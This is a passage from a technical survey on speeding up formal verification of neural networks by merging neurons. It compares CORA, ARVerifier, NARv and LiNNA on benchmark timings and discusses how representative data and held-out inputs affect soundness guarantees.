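The saving was larger on a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, where the average time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. Here CORA also compressed the input image by adding layers that copy the image unchanged and then merging similar pixels within those layers. On average, 28 of the 784 input neurons remained. Merging pixels saves time because a zonotope normally needs a separate vector for every uncertain pixel, and each layer has to process all of these vectors.

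Verifying a feed-forward sigmoid network took only 0.97 seconds per image without merging. Ladner and Althoff report that, for this network and a convolutional one, the time falls roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Their curves show the time for one fixed share of neurons remaining after merging, but CORA raises this share after each failed proof, so an image that needs several attempts takes longer than the curves show.

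The possible reduction also depends on the size of the input region. The next table gives results for the two 6×200 MNIST networks at a bucket tolerance of 0.01. "Verified" is again relative to the original network.

| Pixel tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons left (%) | Sigmoid: verified (%) | ReLU: neurons left (%) | ReLU: verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27.8 | 100 | 28.5 | 100 |
| 0.002 | 30.3 | 99 | 35.6 | 100 |
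| 0.005 | 37.0 | 99 | 55.0 | 100 |

CORA keeps nearly twice the share of ReLU neurons when the pixel tolerance is five times larger. A larger tolerance usually makes a query harder to verify, so CORA removes the fewest neurons where saving time would be most useful.

Ladner and Althoff cite another method, based on interval weights, that can shrink an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons in total. But the resulting output ranges have a radius of up to $10^{17}$, which is far too wide to prove any of the required properties.

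CORA can also reuse a reduced network when a neural network controls a moving system. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, Ladner and Althoff waited until the aircraft had almost settled at its target height. They then took the set of its possible states, enlarged that set by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the network for the enlarged set. CORA could use the reduced network in 60% of the remaining steps. Whenever the possible states left the enlarged set, CORA returned to the original network for a single step. Ladner and Althoff do not report how much time this saved.

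### ARVerifier with three existing verifiers

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* gives the most detailed timings of a full refinement loop. Its tool, ARVerifier, builds and refines the abstract network and uses another verifier for the proofs. The experiments run each of three complete verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Verinet and Marabou, with and without ARVerifier.

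There were 186 ACAS Xu queries and 150 robustness queries on MNIST networks with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each query had a 30-minute limit. The table gives the number of queries solved and, in brackets, the average time per query in seconds.

| Network, pixel tolerance | α,β-CROWN alone | with ARVerifier | Verinet alone | with ARVerifier | Marabou alone | with ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
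| ACAS Xu | 186 (7.88) | 186 (9.52) | 186 (6.18) | 186 (10.82) | 180 (147) | 183 (126) |
| MNIST 2×256, 0.02 | 25 (0.39) | 25 (2.18) | 25 (0.15) | 25 (3.21) | 25 (34.6) | 25 (58.7) |
| MNIST 2×256, 0.05 | 25 (0.31) | 25 (3.26) | 25 (1.45) | 25 (5.69) | 20 (720) | 25 (523) |
| MNIST 4×256, 0.02 | 25 (1.26) | 25 (5.37) | 24 (75.8) | 25 (50.4) | 22 (279) | 23 (241) |
| MNIST 4×256, 0.05 | 19 (497) | 21 (421) | 11 (1,024) | 16 (896) | 7 (1,435) | 11 (1,310) |
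| MNIST 6×256, 0.02 | 24 (77.0) | 25 (51.8) | 21 (290) | 23 (176) | 14 (997) | 16 (884) |
| MNIST 6×256, 0.05 | 12 (941) | 16 (838) | 10 (1,094) | 15 (845) | 4 (1,594) | 5 (1,454) |
| Solved, of 336 | 316 | 323 | 302 | 315 | 272 | 288 |

ARVerifier cut the total time by 11.6% for α,β-CROWN, 18.7% for Verinet and 12.2% for Marabou.

ARVerifier increased the average time on every query set in the table that a verifier could fully solve by itself, and reduced it on every set where the verifier alone left at least one query unsolved. On an easy set, the 4×256 network with a pixel tolerance of 0.02, α,β-CROWN's average time rose from 1.26 to 5.37 seconds. On the hardest set, the 6×256 network with a tolerance of 0.05, α,β-CROWN solved 16 queries with ARVerifier instead of 12.

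This pattern has a simple cause. The averages include unsolved queries, and an unsolved query takes up to 30 minutes. If each one ran for the full 30 minutes, the total times divide as follows:

| Setup | Hours on unsolved queries | Hours on solved queries | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 10.0 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| α,β-CROWN with ARVerifier | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Verinet alone | 17.0 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
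| Verinet with ARVerifier | 10.5 | 3.8 | 14.3 |
| Marabou alone | 32.0 | 10.7 | 42.7 |
| Marabou with ARVerifier | 24.0 | 13.5 | 37.5 |

All three verifiers spent more time on solved queries with ARVerifier, so the whole saving comes from queries that no longer time out. Some of the extra time must have gone into the newly solved queries, which are presumably hard, so these totals don't prove that ARVerifier slowed all the others. The percentages depend heavily on the 30-minute limit, so the number of additional verdicts is a better measure of what ARVerifier achieved: 7 for α,β-CROWN, 13 for Verinet and 16 for Marabou.

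It would therefore make sense to run the verifier alone briefly and start merging only if that fails. On the hardest set, the 12 queries that α,β-CROWN solved took about 11 seconds each by the same calculation, while the 16 solved with ARVerifier took almost five minutes each. A first attempt of one minute would probably have solved most of the easy queries and added little to the time for the others.

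The α,β-CROWN results may also overstate ARVerifier's benefit. The experiments ran α,β-CROWN with default settings, and the same paper leaves it out of a later comparison because it needs manual tuning for each network. With tuning, α,β-CROWN might have solved some of the additional queries without merging.

### Comparison with the older refinement tools

The paper also tests NARv and CEGAR-NN, the tool of Elboher and colleagues, on the same 336 queries. All the loops used Verinet for the proofs, so the results for Verinet alone belong in the comparison too.

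| Setup | Queries solved | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Verinet alone | 302 | 17.6 |
| with CEGAR-NN | 301 | 26.9 |
| with NARv | 306 | 18.1 |
| with ARVerifier | 315 | 14.3 |

CEGAR-NN took 53% longer than Verinet alone and solved one query fewer. NARv solved four more but took slightly longer in total. Of the three, only ARVerifier saved time in this experiment.

The paper reports a 26.64% improvement over NARv, calculated as the time saved divided by ARVerifier's own time. The paper's other percentages are the time saved divided by the slower tool's time. Calculated that way, the improvement over NARv is 21.0%. The 46.87% figure for CEGAR-NN is correct.

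Earlier tests of NARv with Marabou showed much larger savings. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a limit of ten hours per query, NARv cut the average time from 7,085 to 972 seconds at a pixel tolerance of 0.03. At 0.05, Marabou solved 7 of 25 queries alone and 20 with NARv. On a 6×100 network for CIFAR-10, NARv raised the number of solved queries from 16 to 34 out of 48. But it slowed the easiest MNIST queries, raising their average time from 60 to 100 seconds.

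The two sets of experiments probably gave different results because Marabou improved in the meantime. In the ARVerifier tests, Marabou alone solved 20 of 25 queries on an MNIST network of the same shape with the same tolerance of 0.05, even though it had only 30 minutes for each. The images and computers may have differed, but a time limit one-twentieth as long should have made the task harder. Since the newer Marabou seems not to need NARv for most of these queries, a saving measured with one version of a verifier may not hold for the next.

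### How small the abstract networks really are

ARVerifier's abstract networks are about as large as the originals. For the network with 512 hidden neurons, the first abstract network averages 560 hidden neurons at a pixel tolerance of 0.02 and 490 at 0.05. For the network with 1,024, the averages at the same tolerances are 998 and 987.

The preparation step can double a network from 512 neurons to 1,024, so merging has to offset that increase before it makes the network smaller than the original. Merging the 1,024 neurons down to 490 is a 52% reduction from the prepared network but only a 4% reduction from the original. These counts are from before any refinement, which adds neurons back.

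A 4% reduction is unlikely to explain the additional solved queries. NARv's abstract networks were even smaller at a tolerance of 0.05, with 463 and 965 neurons for the same two original networks. Yet on the larger original, NARv solved 13 queries while ARVerifier solved 16, and NARv took longer on average.

One possible explanation is that merging changes how many ReLUs need a case split. Merging two increasing neurons raises the weighted sum, so the new neuron is more likely to be active across the whole region. Merging two decreasing neurons lowers it, so the new neuron is more likely to be inactive across the whole region.

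For example, the neurons $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$ from the earlier sections both switch on at $x = 1$. On the region from 0.5 to 1.5, a verifier may therefore have to split each of them into two cases. The one-sided merge gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$, which never needs a split because its weighted sum is at least 0.5 everywhere in the region. The paper does not count the ReLUs that can switch, so this explanation remains untested.

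### What the leading verifiers do instead

The strongest current tools do not appear to merge neurons. Ladner and colleagues print a description of each of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and none mentions merging, though the descriptions are short and could omit it. Even the description of CORA, which came sixth and whose team includes both Ladner and Althoff, covers only zonotopes, splitting and a method for narrowing down the unsafe inputs.

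The best tools in 2026 combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues note that the same approach had also led in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed that year on 25 sets of benchmarks. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its description lists bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and several other techniques, but not merging.

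The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million for VGGNet-16, an image classifier. Many contain convolutional layers, and some are vision transformers. By comparison, ARVerifier's largest MNIST network has about 0.5 million parameters, and the 6×1000 network in the DeepAbstract tests has about 5.8 million. CORA has reduced a convolutional network with up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, but Ladner and Althoff report only the number of neurons for it, not the verification time.

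Many of the competition's queries are too easy for merging to help. One entry, SuperSimple, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track by only searching for a counterexample and computing linear bounds, without any case splits. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, so there is little room for improvement on most of these benchmarks.

Some queries are harder, though. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, and 2,994 queries timed out at the 1,000-second limit. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, the wider network had 1,433 timeouts and the narrower one had 658. For another pair, trained for a larger tolerance, the two networks had almost the same number of timeouts. Wide networks also have the most neurons to merge, so these queries would be a good test for a sound merging method.

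The time saved would depend on which neurons are removed. Most of the ReLUs that CORA merges always output zero, so a branch-and-bound verifier would never split them anyway. Removing them makes each round of bounds faster to compute but does not reduce the number of splits. By contrast, one of the competition's benchmarks, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that ReLUs that used to stay in one state can switch. The new network computes the same function, but its properties are harder to verify.

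Spurious counterexamples can also guide verification in these tools without any merging. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) keep the whole network and refine only its bounds. When α,β-CROWN's linear bounds are too loose for a proof, their method finds the input at which the bound is lowest. If that input is a spurious counterexample, the method looks for the ReLU whose loose bound contributes most to the failure at that input and splits it next.

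In one of their examples, the input of ReLU A can range from −2 to 18, and that of ReLU B from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and the upper bound on its output is 9, an error of 1. B's input is 0 and the upper bound on its output is 2, an error of 2. If both ReLUs have the same influence on the network's output, splitting B removes twice as much error as splitting A, even though A's wider range would suggest splitting it first.

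Li and colleagues' splitting rule reduced α,β-CROWN's average time by 28% on two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with a standard splitting rule. The average rose by 13% on an MNIST network and by 23% on a wider CIFAR-10 network. A few very hard queries raised the average on the wider network, where the median time fell from 4.39 to 3.04 seconds. These tests used different networks from the ARVerifier tests, so the percentages do not show which approach is better. Unlike merging neurons, however, changing the splitting rule does not require an abstract network, doubling the neurons or a second proof to connect the abstract network to the original.

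## Dependence on representative data

Merging neurons by their activations also requires sample inputs, which a verifier running on the original network does not need. A tool can use the samples to choose which neurons to merge and to calculate the error bound. Unrepresentative samples do more harm when they are used to calculate the bound.

If samples only guide which neurons are merged, as in ARVerifier, poor samples can lead to a larger network and slower verification through loose merges and extra refinement, but they never cause a false proof.

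If the error bound also comes from samples, unrepresentative samples can make the verification unsound. DeepAbstract computes both its groups and its radii from the same samples, so it can merge two neurons that differ only on other inputs and calculate a radius close to zero, with no sign that anything is wrong. LiNNA's theorem depends on its samples in the same way.

### Where the samples come from

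DeepAbstract and LiNNA usually take their samples from the training set. The images need no labels, since the tools only record activations.

Ashok and colleagues did not test DeepAbstract on ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, partly because the method needs data and the benchmark's training and test data were not easily available. They also expected merging to help little in networks with only six layers of 50 neurons, and they could not enlarge these networks to see whether it would help more. The properties that researchers usually verify on ACAS Xu are also hard to express in DeepPoly.

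Merging may still be possible on ACAS Xu without a dataset, because its networks have only five inputs. Taking ten values for each input gives a grid of 100,000 samples that spans the whole input range. The same grid for MNIST would have $10^{784}$ images, nearly all of them noise.

ARVerifier, NARv and the tool of Elboher and colleagues instead generate samples from the verification query, so they can run on ACAS Xu without its training data. These samples also fit the query better than training data do. A region that allows each pixel of one image to change by up to 0.02 will rarely contain any other training image, so training data mostly show how neurons behave outside the region. However, the samples are tailored to a single query, while a network merged using training images can serve many.

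### Adversarial and random inputs

The tools that merge in one direction also use sample inputs to decide when to stop merging. NARv and Elboher et al.'s tool draw these samples at random from the input region.

ARVerifier runs projected gradient descent, a standard attack algorithm, and keeps the inputs that the attack visits. The attack starts from an input in the region and repeatedly takes a small step that brings the original network's output closer to violating the property. If a step leaves the region, the algorithm moves back to the nearest point inside it. Many of the visited inputs lie near the decision boundary, where the output reaches its limit.

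Inputs whose original output is close to the property's limit are better at preventing excessive merging. One-sided merging can only raise the abstract output, and a large increase would violate the property for these inputs but not for inputs whose original output is far below the limit.

The three-neuron network from the refinement section shows the difference. Its output must not exceed 9 for $x_1$ between 0 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a tool merges the neurons with incoming weights (1, −2) and (2, −3), and then merges the result with the third neuron, whose weights are (4, −1).

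| Input | Original output | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (1.1, 0) | 7.7 | 8.8 | 13.2 |

The tool has no reason to stop merging based on the input (0.5, 0.5). An attack would move towards (1.1, 0), where the original network's output is highest and the second merge breaks the limit. If the tool undoes that merge, the proof succeeds without refinement.

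Random inputs would often work in this small example, because the second merge breaks the limit in about a fifth of the region. They are much less effective for images. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of equal size, and each pixel can change by up to $\delta$. An attack changes every pixel by $\delta$ in the harmful direction, so its total effect is 784 times the largest effect of one pixel. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical total is $\sqrt{784/3} \approx 16$ times that effect, or 2% of the attack's total.

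*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* reports an experiment that changed only how the inputs were generated. It ran ARVerifier with Verinet on the MNIST networks with four and six hidden layers, at pixel tolerances of 0.02 and 0.05. Verification was faster with attack inputs in most cases. The paper shows these results only as scatter plots and does not give an average saving. ARVerifier's similarity score uses the same inputs, so some of the benefit may come from better choices of neurons rather than from stopping at the right time.

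Attack inputs cannot supply a sound error bound either, because an attack can miss the input with the largest error.

### LiNNA's errors on unseen images

Chau and colleagues tested whether LiNNA's replacement errors stay small on new images. For each removed neuron, they divided the error on a test image by that neuron's largest error on the training data. A ratio above 1 means the test image caused a larger error than any image used for merging.

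In their introduction, they describe the error on unseen data as always closely bounded by the training error, but their detailed results include exceptions. On a 3×100 MNIST network with 30% of its neurons removed, some neurons had ratios above 1 for at least one test image, although the geometric mean of each neuron's ratios over 100 images was very small.

The geometric mean can be small even when some individual errors are large. For example, ratios of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 2 have a geometric mean of about 0.04, although the last error is twice the largest training error. An error bound depends on the largest ratio.

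Chau and colleagues also varied the reduction rate from 10% to 90%. The largest ratios rose steadily with the reduction rate, but even at 90% the geometric mean stayed below 0.3 in all but one case. The researchers suggest that as LiNNA removes more neurons, failures may become only slightly more common but more severe. The errors were most stable in the first hidden layer and least stable in the last.

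### What held-out inputs can guarantee

Test images can support a probabilistic statement, but they cannot prove a bound for every input. Let $e(\mathbf{x})$ be the error of a finished abstract network on input $\mathbf{x}$, such as the largest difference between its scores and those of the original network. We measure this error on $N$ held-out inputs, which were not used to build either network, and then take one new input.

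The $N + 1$ inputs are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Each input then has the same probability of producing an error larger than all the others. At most one input can do so, which means that these $N + 1$ equal probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore

$$P\Big(e(\mathbf{x}_{N+1}) > \max_{i \le N} e(\mathbf{x}_i)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

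With 999 held-out inputs, the probability is at most 0.1%. The argument works for any network and any distribution of inputs, and each held-out input needs only one run through each network. Statisticians use the same reasoning in conformal prediction. The papers on DeepAbstract, LiNNA and ARVerifier do not use it.

With a failure probability of 0.1%, up to 1,000 of a million new images could exceed the bound on average. The 0.1% is also an average over possible held-out sets, so the failure rate for an unlucky set can be higher. For independent draws, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds $p$ is at most $(1-p)^N$. With $N = 999$ inputs, there is up to a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3%.

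Separate bounds for many neurons weaken the guarantee further. If LiNNA removes 300 neurons and each has its own bound with a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one bound fails on the next image could be as high as 30%. One solution is to divide each removed neuron's error on a held-out image by its largest training error and keep only the largest ratio for each image. If the highest of these ratios among 999 held-out images is 1.4, multiplying every neuron's largest training error by 1.4 gives bounds that all hold together on the next image with at least 99.9% probability.

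The same reasoning shows why some of LiNNA's ratios should exceed 1. If $N$ samples and $M$ test images are exchangeable, a neuron's largest error occurs on a test image with probability $M/(N+M)$, ignoring ties. With 1,000 of each, this would happen for about half the neurons even if the samples had played no part in the merging. Ratios slightly above 1 show that the largest training error is not a safe limit, but they don't mean that LiNNA has failed.

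### Why the held-out inputs must be new

The inputs used for merging cannot provide this guarantee, because the tool chose its groups or coefficients to make the errors on those inputs small. A new input did not affect that choice, so it is not exchangeable with them.

In an extreme case, LiNNA has two samples and keeps two neurons with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can then reproduce a removed neuron's activations $(a, b)$ exactly on these samples, using the coefficients $a$ and $b$, so the largest sample error is zero whatever the removed neuron computes. The error on a third input would probably be above zero almost every time, whereas the $1/(N+1)$ rule, if it applied here, would allow this at most one third of the time.

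This also means that LiNNA needs more samples than the basis has neurons. If a layer keeps 50 neurons as its basis and there are only 50 samples, LiNNA can generally fit every removed neuron perfectly on those samples, so the training errors don't show how well the fit will hold on other inputs.

Images used in other steps cannot serve as held-out inputs either. DeepAbstract's search tests accuracy on a set of images to choose the number of groups, and LiNNA's refinement uses the images it is correcting to choose which neurons to restore. The original network's training images are also unsuitable, because training may have changed how the neurons respond to them.

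### Attacks and changed inputs

The probability applies only if the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. An attacker can break this condition by studying the network and choosing an input that causes a large error. Suppose the abstract network is badly wrong on a set of inputs that make up 0.01% of normal traffic. A held-out set of 999 inputs would contain none of them about 90% of the time, but an attacker could use one on every attempt.

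A robustness query has the same problem, even without an attacker. It covers every image in the region, including images with combinations of pixel changes that would almost never occur naturally, so a counterexample can exist even when the average failure rate is low.

The guarantee can extend to whole regions if $e(\mathbf{x})$ is a sound bound on the largest error anywhere within the tolerance around $\mathbf{x}$. The error throughout the region around the next image would then stay within the largest bound among 999 held-out images with a probability of at least 99.9%. Calculating those 999 bounds first with a sound method would make sense only if many more images followed. The result would still be a probability for a randomly drawn image, not a proof about a particular one.

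The inputs can also change without anyone intending harm. If a new camera produces images with grey corners instead of black ones, the held-out images no longer represent what the network receives. If this change alters the probability of any event by at most $d$, the failure probability for independent draws is at most $1/(N+1) + d$. A $d$ of 5% would raise the limit from 0.1% to 5.1%. Users seldom know $d$, so they would have to collect new held-out data.

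CORA avoids this difficulty, because it can calculate new bounds for a new input region without collecting any data.

### Missing measurements of sample size and shift

Nobody appears to have measured how the groups change when the number of samples or their distribution changes. Ashok and colleagues do not report how many samples they used. Chau and colleagues write that sample sets can be quite small, but they do not test different sizes. The ARVerifier experiments compare two kinds of input but do not vary the number of inputs.

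One theoretical result covers sample size in a method similar to LiNNA. *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* includes a bound on the average squared difference between a network with one hidden layer and its compressed version. It applies even though the method uses the same samples to compress the network, because the bound allows for every function that a network of that size could compute. With $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden neurons and $n$ independent samples, the allowance is roughly proportional to

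$$\sqrt{\frac{2p \log(en/p)}{n}}, \qquad p = \zeta\, dm \log(dm),$$

where $\zeta$ is an unspecified constant.

For 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, $p$ is about 880,000 if $\zeta = 1$. It then takes nearly five million samples to bring the allowance below the largest possible error, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. According to a remark in the paper, this part of the bound is probably loose. The result also limits only the average error, so individual errors can be much larger.

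The closest experiment, from the same paper, removed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from the samples used for compression. The original network, an image classifier called VGG16, was trained on all ten. After compression halved the computation, accuracy on the missing class fell by only a few percentage points, without retraining. Deleting the parts of the network with the smallest weights instead eliminated almost all accuracy on that class. This suggests that the other nine classes activate many of the features the missing one needs. But the experiment measured only accuracy, and omitting a class of ordinary photographs changes the data less than a new camera or an attack would.

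Research on pruning, which deletes weights or neurons and then retrains the network, gives more reason for caution. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) tested pruned image classifiers on noisy images and on images with changes in weather, brightness and contrast. It measured how much of each network could be removed before it performed worse than the original. The amount varied widely between tests, and a pruned network that was as accurate as the original on ordinary test images could perform much worse than the original on altered ones.

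Two of the four pruning methods that Liebenwein and colleagues tested use sample activations to decide what to remove, and the other two use only weights. Poor samples at that step therefore cannot be the only cause of the fragility. Retraining may also contribute, and because DeepAbstract and LiNNA do not retrain, the effect may differ in size for them. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if the inputs may change unexpectedly after deployment.
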